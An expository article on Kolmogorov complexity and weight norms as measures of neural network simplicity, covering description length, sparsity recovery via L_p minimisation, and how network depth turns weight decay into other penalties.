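# Kolmogorov complexity and weight norms as measures of neural network simplicity

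## Kolmogorov complexity, description length and weight norms

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, such as a text or a mathematical function, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. It provides a very general definition of simplicity, in which simple objects are those with short programs. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. A weight norm is a single number that measures how large the weights are.

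Kolmogorov complexity and weight norms both bear on why neural networks generalise, that is, why they give good answers on data outside the training set. Networks often have far more weights than training examples, so they can memorise random noise, and classical statistics gives little reason to expect them to do anything better. Yet, as Musat (2026) recounts in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, once the weights outnumber the examples, adding more weights improves predictions on new data, an effect called double descent. Keeping the weights small also helps. In some experiments, a network first memorises its training set and then, with only steady pressure towards smaller weights, starts to get new cases right, which researchers call grokking. One explanation is that small weights produce a simple function, and that simple functions are more often the true ones. The first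 part of this explanation is a mathematical claim that depends on what "simple" means.

Predicting from data requires preferring some functions over others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with an unknown function f that maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions agree with these observations, and they split evenly among the 19 possible values of f(0), so the data favour none of those values. Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 modulo 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. Experience with earlier functions doesn't solve this, because learning which functions to expect is a prediction problem with the same even split. A preference for f(x) = x must therefore be assumed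 in advance. Kolmogorov complexity is one way to specify which functions to prefer.

### The shortest program

Program length can distinguish between strings that a fair coin is equally likely to produce. Suppose one string of a million binary digits is 01 repeated 500,000 times, and another records a million tosses of a fair coin. A fair coin produces each string with probability one in 2^1,000,000. The Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces the first string and is only 18 characters, or 144 bits, long. For the second, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the whole string.

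*A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x as K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }. Here U is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and ℓ(p) is the length in bits of a program p that outputs x and halts. The complexity K(f) of a function f is the length of the shortest program that returns f(x) for every input x. A string recording a million fair coin tosses is very unlikely to have a program more than 20 bits shorter than itself. There are fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in a million of the 2^1,000,000 possible strings can have a program that short.

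Theorists usually require programs to be *prefix-free*, which means that no valid program is the beginning of another. This ensures that the machine can detect where a program ends.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the machine used to define it, but the invariance theorem limits how much. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states that there is a universal machine U such that, for any other machine T, some constant b_T satisfies K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b_T for every string x. The constant is roughly the length of an interpreter for T written for U. Switching from Python to LISP therefore changes the complexity of any string by at most the size of an interpreter, however long the string is. Not every universal machine satisfies such a bound. For example, a machine might read program number q as a row of q ones, so a program that takes 30 bits on U could take about a billion.

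The constant in "up to a constant" can be very large. For any million-bit string of coin tosses, one can build a machine that prints the string on reading the single digit 0, and on reading 1 passes the rest of its input to U. This machine is at most one bit worse than U on every string, yet on it the coin tosses have complexity 1. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that for two fixed machines, the complexities per digit converge as the string grows, but for a fixed string, the gap can be arbitrarily large depending on the machines chosen. The choice of machine therefore doesn't affect theorems about K as it tends to infinity, but it can affect statements about one small network.

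Ebtekar and colleagues accept this dependence and measure the length of a program relative to the information that someone already has. The shortest way to specify *Hamlet* may be the full text for a reader with no prior information, the compressed file for a reader with decompression software, and the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who has memorised the play. On their account, a good learner favours what is accessible given the information it already has, and absolute simplicity plays no role. Sterkenburg is more sceptical, arguing that the advice to prefer short descriptions is empty until somebody argues for a particular measure of description length, because any computable method of prediction corresponds to some such measure.

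The other difficulty with K is that no program can compute it. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. We could put it in a loop that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity of at least a million bits. The loop might add a thousand bits, and the number one million takes about twenty. The resulting program of about 11,000 bits would print a string that no program shorter than a million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the supposed program cannot exist. The practical obstacle is the halting problem. To be sure that no shorter program prints x, one would have to run all the shorter ones, but some never stop, and there is no general way to tell which.

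K(x) can be approximated from above by running all programs in parallel for longer and longer and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has printed x. That length never increases and eventually reaches K(x), though nobody can know when it has. The combined length of a compressed file and its decompressor gives a cruder upper bound. Much of the appeal of weight norms is that they are quick to compute and, if they tracked K, could stand in for a quantity that cannot be computed.

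### Two-part codes and the universal prior

Most real data sets have a pattern with exceptions, so it is natural to describe them in two parts, a model and whatever the model leaves unexplained. Suppose a string of a million binary digits contains 100,000 ones scattered at random. The model "each digit is a one with probability 1/10" takes a few dozen bits at most, and a code that uses those odds needs about 0.469 bits per digit, so the total is about 469,000 bits instead of a million. The survey *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the general rule that K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a constant, for any computable probability distribution P. Using two parts doesn't make the shortest description essentially longer, because according to *Meaningful Information* it can always take the form of a machine followed by a program for that machine.

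The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to choose the model that minimises the total length of two descriptions. For a neural network, the first describes the network and the second describes the training answers, given the network's predictions. Random labels for 50,000 pictures, with ten possible labels, take about 166,000 bits to write down. A network that has memorised them reduces the second description to nothing, but its own description must then contain those 166,000 bits, so the total is no shorter. If the labels follow a rule, the description of a network that computes the rule needs to contain only the rule.

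Solomonoff expressed the same idea in terms of probability. His universal prior gives each function f a starting weight proportional to 2^(−K(f)), so every extra bit of program halves the weight. Because the programs are prefix-free, these weights add up to a finite total. (Solomonoff's own construction counts every program for an object, weighted by the probability that coin tosses would produce it; the shortest program contributes most.) After data S come in, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of f by P(S | f), the probability of the data if f is right. Taking minus the logarithm of the product gives K(f) − log₂ P(S | f), which is a two-part code length. The most probable function given the data is therefore the one with the shortest two-part description. In the example with 19 numbers, a program for the cubic has to spell out coefficients that a program for f(x) = x doesn't need, and ten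 additional bits would cut its starting weight to less than a thousandth of the weight of f(x) = x. The cubic needs the longer program on any ordinary machine, though one could build a machine on which it doesn't.

### Counting weights and measuring them

θ is the list of all the weights in a network. The crudest measure of its size is the non-zero count, ‖θ‖₀. The L_p cost, ‖θ‖_p^p, is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power p. For the weights (4, 0, −1, 0.25), the sums are as follows.

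| Weight | p = 2 | p = 1 | p = 1/2 | Non-zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 17.0625 | 5.25 | 3.5 | 3 |

The L_p norm is the p-th root of the cost, so the L_2 norm here is √17.0625, or about 4.13. For p below 1 it is not a true norm, because a true norm of a sum never exceeds the sum of the norms. With p = 1/2, for example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have an L_{1/2} value of 1, but their sum, (1, 1), has a value of 4.

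The measures can disagree about which of two lists is smaller. The list (2, 2, 2, 2) has an L_2 cost of 16, which is less than the other list's 17.0625. But it is larger by the other three measures, with an L_1 cost of 8, an L_{1/2} cost of about 5.66 and four non-zero weights.

Weight decay is the standard method for keeping weights small. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that reduces the training error; weight decay also multiplies each weight by a number just below 1 at every step. If η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay, the new weight is (1 − ηλ)w minus η times the slope of the error. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖₂² to the error gives the same update, so people often use "weight decay" and "L_2 penalty" interchangeably. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 the multiplier is 0.999, and a weight that does not affect the error halves about every 693 steps. Large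 modern networks are usually trained with a more elaborate gradient step and the shrinking applied separately, and Musat notes that weight decay can then no longer be interpreted as a penalty in the classical way.

### Three questions about one network

Calling a neural network simple can mean at least three things, and arguments about weight norms often switch between them. It can mean that the list of weights θ has low Kolmogorov complexity K(θ), the length of the shortest program that prints the weights. It can mean that the function f the network computes has low complexity K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes the same outputs by any method, with or without a network. Or it can mean that f has a small minimum weight norm, the smallest L_p norm among networks of any size that compute f.

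The function's complexity K(f) is at most the weights' complexity K(θ) plus a constant, because a fixed program can run the network given its weights and layout. K(θ) has no such bound in terms of K(f). Consider a network with 1,000 hidden neurons and 1,000 outputs, in which every weight into the hidden neurons is zero and each of the million weights out of them is a random 8-bit number. With no bias terms and the usual ReLU activation, which passes positive signals and sets negative ones to zero, the hidden neurons always output zero, so the network returns a thousand zeros for any input. Its weights have a complexity of about eight million bits, but a one-line program computes its function, and the minimum weight norm is 0 because a network with all weights set to zero computes the same function. An argument from the complexity of the weights to that of the function must first remove such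 irrelevant weights, and Musat's proof begins by pruning neurons with no incoming connections. Since the random weights have no effect on the error, weight decay would also remove them, though more slowly.

The relation between a function's complexity and its minimum weight norm is far less obvious. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, call the minimum norm the "representational cost" and argue that training with small weights minimises it once a network is large enough to fit anything. Earlier work by Savarese and colleagues gives the exact cost for networks with one input, one output and a single hidden layer of any width. The cost is the minimum of half the sum of squared weights, leaving out the constant terms. It equals the larger of two quantities: the total amount by which the function's slope changes from left to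 right, and the absolute value of the sum of its slopes at the two far ends. The function |x| has one corner, where the slope goes from −1 to 1, so its cost is 2.

A staircase of fifty gentle ramps has a hundred corners at irregular places, with a slope change of 0.02 at each. The slope changes add up to 2 in absolute value, as they do for |x|, and the far ends are flat, so the staircase has the same minimum weight norm as |x|. Yet listing the positions of its corners to eight bits each takes 800 bits. In this setting, with weights of unlimited precision and no loops, the minimum weight norm measures how much a function bends, not how long its description is. Musat proves that the two are related under other assumptions. For networks that apply the same block repeatedly until it signals a halt, and whose weights come from a fixed finite set of values, the minimum weight norm is proportional,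 in the limit, to K(f) divided by its logarithm.

### Two results from the 1990s

Both measures predate modern deep learning. Bartlett (1996) argued in *For valid generalization* that how large a network's weights are matters more than how many it has. At the time, the available guarantees required the number of training examples to grow at least as quickly as the number of weights, yet networks in practice often did well with considerably fewer examples than weights. Bartlett considered networks of ℓ layers with smooth, bounded activations, in which the absolute values of the weights at each neuron sum to at most A (an L_1 limit). The chance of error on a new case is then at most an estimate from the training set plus a term of order (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((log n)/m), up to logarithmic factors, where m is the number of training examples, n the number of inputs and c a constant. This bound does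 not include the number of neurons or the number of weights.

The estimate from the training set counts both mistakes and correct answers with too small a margin. The theorem depends on this stricter count, because a very wide network with small weights may still be able to sort many points in every possible way, but it cannot do so by a clear margin for many points. Bartlett took the result as support for weight decay. The second term grows steeply with A. With three layers, A is raised to the sixth power, so doubling the permitted weights multiplies the term by 64, and making up for that takes about 4,000 times as many examples. The theorem concerns only prediction error, not programs or description length.

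Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) searches for short programs that print a network's weights, without using gradients. It uses Leonid Levin's scheme for handling programs that never halt, which limits how long each program runs. Within a round, each additional unit of program length halves the number of steps allowed, and each new round doubles every program's allowance. In one test, a single layer of 100 weights had to learn from three examples to count how many of its 100 binary inputs were on. The solution is to set every weight to 1.

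In *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity*, Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) rebuilt the experiment on a small machine with 13 instructions. Their search found two solutions after running 74 programs, each four symbols long. One amounts to "write a 1, then go back to the start". Both gave the right weights for every possible input.

This solution is the reverse of the network full of random numbers. Its list of weights is about as simple as a list can be, but it is large by every measure in the table above, with all 100 weights non-zero and an L_2 cost of 100. If each input is on half the time, roughly one input in eight is off in all three examples. The exact fit with the smallest sum of squares gives each of those inputs a weight of zero, so the network fails to count them in new examples. The short program therefore generalises from three examples where the small weights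 fail, at least for a single layer of fixed size that cannot loop. However, according to Schmidhuber's abstract, the search was feasible only for toy problems.

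## When an L_p norm counts the non-zero weights

A network with few non-zero weights takes few bits to write down, so the non-zero count is a natural stand-in for description length. However, Barth and von Petersenn (2025), in *Efficient compression of neural networks and datasets*, point out that the count is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot minimise it directly, and that minimising it exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. An L_p penalty changes continuously with the weights, so training can lower it a little at each step.

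Whether the cost can replace the count depends on the claim. The claim that a network with a small L_2 cost has a short description requires the cost and the count to stay within a constant factor of each other. The claim that weight decay finds the sparsest network, the one with the fewest non-zero weights, requires the network with the lowest cost to also have the lowest count. Either condition can hold without the other.

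### Weights on a grid

With fixed precision, every weight is a whole multiple of δ and no larger than M in size. A weight that isn't zero must then have an absolute value between δ and M, so its p-th power lies between δ^p and M^p. Zero weights add nothing. Summing over the non-zero weights gives

δ^p ‖θ‖₀ ≤ ‖θ‖_p^p ≤ M^p ‖θ‖₀.

If every non-zero weight has magnitude between δ and M, the L_p cost (the sum of |w|^p) lies between δ^p and M^p times the number of non-zero weights. *Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) states this for p of at least 1, but the argument works for any positive p. For example, the weights (1, 1/8, 0, −1/2) have three non-zero entries, with δ = 1/8 and M = 1. Their L_1 cost is 1.625, which lies between 3/8 and 3. Their L_2 cost is about 1.27, between 3/64 and 3, and their L_{1/2} cost is about 2.06, between about 1.06 and 3.

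The two sides of the inequality differ by a factor of (M/δ)^p. For ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, this factor is 1 and the sum of |w|^p equals the number of non-zero weights for every p. For δ = 1/128 and M = 1, the factor is 128 when p = 1 and 16,384 when p = 2, so one weight of 1 adds as much to the sum of squares as 16,384 weights of 1/128. The factor falls to about 11 at p = 1/2 and 1.6 at p = 0.1.

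The factor doesn't depend on the size of the network, so it matters less as networks grow. With the same grid, if the count rises from a thousand to a billion, the L_2 cost must rise at least 61-fold. But a network with a hundred times as many non-zero weights as another may still have the lower L_2 cost. Musat's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity applies in the limit of long strings, so a constant factor is good enough for it.

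Musat makes two claims that are stronger than the inequality supports. The first is that the constants grow only in proportion to the number of bits per weight. This holds when the theorem uses the non-zero count, but when the L_2 cost replaces the count, the factor (M/δ)² roughly quadruples with every additional bit. The second is that the L_2 cost tracks the count exactly in networks with 4-bit and 8-bit integer weights. The match is exact only for ternary weights. For integers from −7 to 7 the two can differ by a factor of 49, and for integers from −127 to 127 by a factor of 16,129.

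Most networks use floating-point numbers, which are unevenly spaced. A half-precision number (fp16) uses 10 bits for its digits and 5 for a power of two. Neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart just above 1, 1 apart just above 1,024, and about 0.00000006 apart near zero. All are still multiples of the smallest one, 2^(−24), and none exceeds 65,504, so the inequality applies. But M/δ is about 1.1 trillion, and for p = 2 the factor is about 10^24, far more than the number of weights in any network. For the bf16 format, which has fewer digits but a wider range, M/δ is above 10^78. The inequality holds for both formats but is too loose to be useful.

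Replacing δ and M with the smallest and largest non-zero weights in a particular network gives a more useful version. If they are 0.001 and 1, the factor is 1,000 for p = 1 and a million for p = 2. The number format doesn't guarantee such a range, and weight decay doesn't reliably turn small weights into zeros. Suppose each step multiplies a half-precision weight by 0.999 and rounds to the nearest available number. The weight shrinks to about 0.00003 and then stays there, because the next reduction is less than half the spacing between available numbers and rounding cancels it. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, which lets them get much closer to zero before they stop shrinking.

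### Splitting a weight

Real-valued weights have no smallest non-zero size, so the lower bound in the inequality becomes zero. A network can then have any number of non-zero weights while adding almost nothing to its L_p norm.

Suppose that m neurons all carry the same signal and that a neuron in the next layer needs this signal with a total weight of 1. One connection of weight 1 has the same effect as m connections of weight 1/m. The L_p penalty of the m connections is m × (1/m)^p = m^(1−p). With ten connections, this is 0.1 for p = 2, 1 for p = 1 and about 3.16 for p = 1/2. If p is above 1, the penalty is smallest when the weight is spread evenly over all m connections, and as m grows, the penalty tends to zero while the number of non-zero weights grows without limit. If p = 1, splitting the weight doesn't change the penalty. If p is below 1, a single connection has the smallest penalty.

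A grid puts an end to the splitting when the pieces reach size δ. With δ = 1/128, the lowest L_2 cost comes from 128 connections of 1/128 each, and this cost is 1/128. More generally, the inequality limits how far the cheapest network can be from the sparsest one. If θ_p has the lowest L_p cost among networks that compute a function and θ_0 has the fewest non-zero weights, then

δ^p ‖θ_p‖₀ ≤ ‖θ_p‖_p^p ≤ ‖θ_0‖_p^p ≤ M^p ‖θ_0‖₀.

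The network with the smallest sum of |w|^p therefore has at most (M/δ)^p times as many non-zero weights as the sparsest network. Since counts are whole numbers, the two networks have the same number of non-zero weights if k(M/δ)^p is less than k + 1, where k is the sparsest network's count. For δ = 1/128 and M = 1, that means p below 1/7 if k = 1 and p below about 0.0002 if k = 1,000. In the second case, every non-zero weight adds between 0.999 and 1 to the sum, so the sum is almost equal to the non-zero count and is no easier to minimise.

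### Choosing among exact fits

This guarantee only covers the worst case, and larger values of p often work. The most precise results on when they do come from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from a small number of measurements. Its usual problem is the same as fitting a single linear layer. Each row of a matrix A holds the inputs for one training example, y lists the correct answers, and the weights z must satisfy Az = y. With more weights than examples, there are usually infinitely many exact fits.

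Suppose there are two examples and three inputs. The inputs' values on the two examples are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), and the correct answers are (0.4, 0.4). If the third weight is t, the other two must both be 0.4(1 − t) to fit the examples exactly. The sparsest fit has t = 1 and uses only the third input. The table compares it with the fit that has the lowest L_1 norm and the fit that has the lowest L_2 norm.

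| Weights | L_2 cost | L_1 cost | L_{1/2} cost | Non-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.4, 0) | 0.32 | 0.8 | 1.26 | 2 |
| (0.303, 0.303, 0.242) | 0.242 | 0.848 | 1.59 | 3 |

Minimising the L_2 penalty gives three non-zero weights, and minimising the L_1 penalty gives two. For p below 1, the penalty rises and then falls as t goes from 0 to 1, so the minimum is at one end. The penalties at the two ends are 2 × 0.4^p and 1, which are equal at p = ln 2 / ln 2.5, or about 0.756. For any smaller p, the sparsest fit has the lowest penalty.

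The L_1 cost leads to the wrong fit here because the third input is small and so needs a large weight. If we multiply that input by 1.77 so that its column has length 1, the sparsest fit needs a weight of only 0.57, which is less than 0.8, so it also minimises the L_1 cost. Changing the units of the inputs can change every L_p cost but not the non-zero count.

### When L_1 is enough

Adding (0.4, 0.4, −1) to any fit in the example leaves both predictions unchanged. The lists v with Av = 0, such as this one, make up the null space of A, and they determine whether L_1 finds sparse solutions. A matrix has the *null space property* of order s if, for every non-zero v in its null space and every choice of at most s positions, the absolute values of v at those positions add up to less than those at all the other positions. According to *What is the Largest Sparsity Pattern that Can Be Recovered*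 (2019), A has this property exactly when every list with at most s non-zero entries is the only L_1 minimiser among the fits that share its predictions.

To prove this, let x be non-zero only on a set S of s positions. Any other fit is x + v for some non-zero v in the null space. Moving from x to x + v reduces the L_1 norm on S by at most the sum of |v| over S, and adds the sum of |v| over the remaining positions. If the second sum is always larger, x is the only fit with the smallest L_1 norm. Conversely, suppose that for some non-zero v in the null space, the sum of |v| over S is at least the sum over the remaining positions. Let x be the part of v on S. Because Av = 0, negating the rest of v gives a vector with the same predictions as x and an L_1 norm that is no larger, so x isn't the only minimiser.

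In the example, the third entry of v = (0.4, 0.4, −1) has absolute value 1, while the absolute values of the other two sum to 0.8, so the property fails even for s = 1. With p-th powers in place of absolute values, the condition becomes 1 < 2 × 0.4^p, which holds for p below 0.756, the same threshold as before. According to *On the Performance of Sparse Recovery via L_p-minimization* (2010), if this version of the property holds for one p, it holds for every smaller p.

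There is some reason to expect the property to hold in practice. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that a violation requires a vector v in the null space with at least half of its total size on s positions, and that the null space of a random matrix is unlikely to contain such a vector when s is much smaller than the number of weights. However, the inputs to a layer of a trained network are not random. If two neurons carry the same signal, then (1, −1, 0, ..., 0) is in the null space, and the property fails for every p.

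Researchers often work with the *restricted isometry property* instead, which Candès and Tao introduced. Its constant ρ_k is the smallest number for which

(1 − ρ_k)‖x‖₂² ≤ ‖Ax‖₂² ≤ (1 + ρ_k)‖x‖₂²

holds for every x with at most k non-zero entries. (The usual symbol is δ_k, but δ already stands for the grid spacing here.) A small ρ_k means that any k columns of A behave almost like perpendicular columns of length 1. The condition is sufficient for L_1 recovery but not necessary, and mathematicians spent several years finding the weakest version that works. *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009) reports that ρ_2k below 0.472 was known to be enough, and that Davies and Gribonval had built examples in which L_1 fails when ρ_2k is 1/√2, about 0.707, or more. *Sparse Representation of a Polytope and Recovery of Sparse Signals* (2013) closed the gap by proving that anything below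 1/√2 is enough.

In our example, ρ_2 is about 0.865. Rescaling the whole matrix can reduce it only to 0.795, so the theorem correctly gives no guarantee about L_1.

### When p is below 1

Smaller values of p work under a much weaker condition on the matrix. *When is P such that l_0-minimization Equals to l_p-minimization* (2015) recounts Chartrand's result that if ρ_(2s+1) is below 1, some p above zero recovers every list with s non-zero entries. This condition is close to the weakest possible, because if ρ_2s were 1 or more however the matrix was scaled, two different lists with s non-zero entries could fit the same data, and no method could tell which one was correct.

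Peng, Yue and Li (2015), in *NP/CLP Equivalence*, dropped the condition on the matrix altogether. They proved that for every system Az = y with more unknowns than equations there is a threshold, above zero, below which every L_p minimiser is also a sparsest solution. Their argument resembles the one for weights on a grid. For p below 1 the cost is strictly concave in the absolute values of the weights, so its minimum must lie at a corner of the region that the equations allow. The region has finitely many corners, so there is a smallest non-zero entry r_m among them, which plays the part of δ, and a largest entry r, which plays the part of M. If the sparsest solution has k non-zero entries, any p below

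ln((k + 1)/k) / ln(r/r_m)

is small enough. For the example above, k = 1, r = 1 and r_m = 0.4, and the formula gives ln 2 / ln 2.5, which happens to be the exact threshold.

For a given problem, lowering p does not always give a sparser solution. Peng and colleagues constructed a system of three equations in four unknowns whose solutions include (1.45, 2, 0, 0), which is the sparsest, and (0.1, 0, 3, 0.4).

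| p | Cost of (1.45, 2, 0, 0) | Cost of (0.1, 0, 3, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 3.5 |
| 0.95 | 3.355 | 3.371 |
| 0.8 | 3.087 | 3.047 |
| 0.5 | 2.618 | 2.681 |

The sparsest solution has the smallest L_p norm at p = 1 and p = 0.5, but at p = 0.8 a solution with three non-zero weights has a smaller one. This doesn't contradict the result that if the null space property holds at one p, it holds at every smaller p, because that property concerns all sparse lists at once, and it fails for this matrix at p = 1. Their formula guarantees that the sparsest solution has the smallest norm only for p below 0.135, so it can be much stricter than necessary.

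The larger difficulty is finding the minimum. An L_1 problem is convex, so any local minimum is a global one, and standard software solves it efficiently. According to *Recovery of sparsest signals via ℓ^q-minimization* (2010), problems with an exponent below 1 are harder because they are neither convex nor smooth. The three-input example shows the difficulty. At p = 1/2 the fit (0.4, 0.4, 0) has a penalty of 1.26, and a small move towards the fit with the lower penalty, with t = 0.01, raises it to 1.36, because the square root of a small number is comparatively large. A method that only takes steps that lower the penalty will stay at (0.4, 0.4, 0). The theorem about small p therefore describes the best solution but gives no way to find it, as one would expect when the original problem is NP-hard.

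Barth and von Petersenn test replacing the count with the sum of 1 − e^(−β|w|) over all weights w, which avoids the infinitely steep slope at zero. For the weights (1, 1/8, 0, −1/2), the sum is about 2.38 with β = 5 and 2.998 with β = 50. Each weight adds at most 1, whereas an L_p penalty keeps growing with the size of the weight. Choosing β involves the same compromise as choosing p, since a larger β approximates the count more closely but makes the sum almost flat for large weights.

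### A hidden layer

In a linear problem the inputs are fixed, but a network with a hidden layer also learns the features that its last layer combines. This makes the number of possible columns infinite, so the corner argument doesn't apply directly. *Global Minimizers of ℓ^p-Regularized Objectives Yield the Sparsest ReLU Neural Networks* (Nakhleh and Nowak, 2025) extends the argument to networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and one output.

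With one input, each neuron adds a corner to the graph of the function, and the change of slope there is the product of the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. Nakhleh and Nowak penalise the sum of |change of slope|^p. At p = 1 this is the cost from the previous section, where a staircase with a hundred corners of 0.02 each had the same cost as |x|, which has one corner of 2. At p = 1/2 the staircase has a cost of about 14.1 and |x| about 1.41. Spreading a bend over m equal corners is the same operation as splitting a weight into m equal parts, and it multiplies the cost by the same factor, m^(1−p).

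Minimising the L_1 norm doesn't determine the number of neurons. When the data bend the same way over several points in a row, a curve can often make the bend with a few corners or with thousands and have the same L_1 norm, and the L_1 minimisers include networks with arbitrarily many neurons. For p strictly between 0 and 1, Nakhleh and Nowak proved that the function through N data points with the smallest L_p norm has at most N − 2 corners. It is also one of the L_1 minimisers, so its weights remain small, and it is unique for all but finitely many values of p. When p is below a threshold that depends on the data, this function has the fewest corners possible. If the data never bend the same way at more than two points in a row, this is true for every p between 0 and 1.

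For networks with several inputs, the proof shows only that the threshold exists, and the sparsest network is the one with the fewest non-zero incoming weights and biases. The proof uses the fact that a ReLU neuron is either on or off for each example. N examples allow only finitely many on-off patterns, and grouping the neurons by pattern turns the problem back into a linear system with some extra inequalities, where the minimum is again at a corner. Computing the threshold this way could require listing exponentially many corners. Deep networks and networks with several outputs are left for future work.

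They also trained small networks on two synthetic data sets with an L_p penalty (p = 0.4, 0.7 or 1), and compared them with networks trained with weight decay or no penalty. The L_p networks became much sparser, and earlier in training. The p = 0.4 networks were the sparsest, and on the data set with one input they reached the true minimum. The problems were tiny, so the experiments don't show whether local minima would be an obstacle at a realistic size.

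### How depth lowers p

Weight decay penalises squares, and so far p = 2 has looked like the worst choice. But depth changes what the squares add up to. Suppose a signal passes through L weights in a row, a_1 to a_L, whose product is w. The average of several positive numbers is never less than their geometric mean, so

(a_1² + ... + a_L²)/L ≥ (a_1² × ... × a_L²)^(1/L) = |w|^(2/L).

The two sides are equal when all the weights have the same size. The smallest possible sum of squares is therefore L|w|^(2/L), so an L_2 penalty on the individual weights acts as an L_p penalty on their product, with p = 2/L. Two layers give p = 1 and four layers give p = 1/2. For example, the penalty for a product of 1/16 is 1/256 with a single weight, 1/8 with two weights of 1/4, and 1 with four weights of 1/2. Dividing by the penalty for a product of 1, which is L, gives 1/256, 1/16 and 1/4, so small products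 are penalized relatively more as the network gets deeper.

Whole networks behave like this if each input has its own chain of weights and the chains only meet at the output. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, call these diagonal networks. They show that with d layers and one output, the smallest sum of squared weights that gives a linear function with coefficients β is d times the sum of |β_i|^p, where p = 2/d. In the three-input example with two layers, this gives 1.6 for (0.4, 0.4, 0) and 2 for (0, 0, 1), so the less sparse fit still has the smaller sum of squares. With three layers, p is 2/3, which is below the threshold of 0.756. The values are then about 3.26 and 3, so ordinary weight decay has its minimum at the sparsest fit.

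Dai and colleagues also prove that a linear network without shared weights can turn an L_2 penalty into an L_p penalty only if 2/p is a whole number. Depth can therefore produce p = 1, 2/3, 1/2 and so on, but not 0.7.

The layout of the connections matters as much as the depth. In a fully connected linear network with one output, the smallest sum of squared weights is d‖β‖₂^(2/d), which depends on β only through its Euclidean length. The first layer can combine all the inputs in the right proportions into a single number, which the later layers pass on, so the later layers add no penalty for using many inputs. In the example, the fit with the smallest sum is (0.303, 0.303, 0.242) at any depth, and it uses all three inputs.

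With several outputs, the function is a matrix, and depth affects its *singular values*, the factors by which the matrix stretches its inputs along certain perpendicular directions. The number of non-zero singular values is the rank. Dai and colleagues show that the smallest sum of squared weights that can produce the matrix in a network with d layers is d times the sum of its singular values, each raised to the power 2/d. Minimising this favours low rank, which is different from having few non-zero entries. In a four-layer network, the minimum for a 10 × 10 matrix full of ones is 4√10, or about 12.6, because the matrix has rank 1 and its only non-zero singular value is 10. The minimum for the 10 × 10 identity matrix, which copies its input, is 40, because it has ten singular values of 1, although it has only 10 non-zero entries against 100.

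Counting the network's non-zero weights instead of the matrix's non-zero entries reverses the comparison. Four layers can produce the matrix of ones with 22 non-zero weights, by adding the inputs together, passing on the total and copying it to each output. The identity needs at least 10 in every layer, or 40 in all. The L_2 norm and the number of non-zero weights therefore agree that the matrix of ones is simpler. They disagree in the example with one output, where the fit with the smallest L_2 norm uses three inputs although one would be enough.

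Other architectures give other measures. In convolutional networks whose filters span the whole input, the L_{2/d} penalty applies to the Fourier coefficients of β, so a pure wave has a small penalty even though all of its entries may be non-zero. Residual networks have shortcuts that skip layers, and their penalty is close to that of the shallowest path for small functions and the deepest path for large ones. The chain formula suggests why, since a weight of 0.1 has a penalty of 0.01 on its own and 0.2 as a product of two weights, whereas a weight of 10 has a penalty of 100 on its own and 20 as a product of two.

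### From linear networks to ReLU networks

Dai and colleagues warn that non-linear networks may behave very differently from the linear ones they study, but the two-layer calculation still applies to ReLU networks. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves its output unchanged, so weight decay can balance the two as it does in a product of two numbers. If the incoming weights form a list u and the outgoing weight is a, the smallest sum of squares this rescaling can reach is 2|a|‖u‖₂. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers* (2023) describes weight decay on a two-layer ReLU network as equivalent to an L_1 penalty on the outgoing weights, with every neuron's incoming weights fixed at length 1.

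This favours functions that a few neurons can express, but, as usual with L_1, splitting a neuron into several copies does not increase the penalty. The penalty also does not encourage zeros among a neuron's incoming weights, because it measures them by their Euclidean length. For example, if a neuron receives two identical inputs, the penalty is lowest when their weights are equal.

The same paper examines networks with linear layers before the ReLU layer. With L layers in total, the incoming weights of all the ReLU neurons form a matrix that is the product of L − 1 others, and the penalty includes the sum of this matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2/(L − 1). As in the linear case, this favours low rank. The favoured functions depend on the input only through a few directions, although each direction may involve every input variable.

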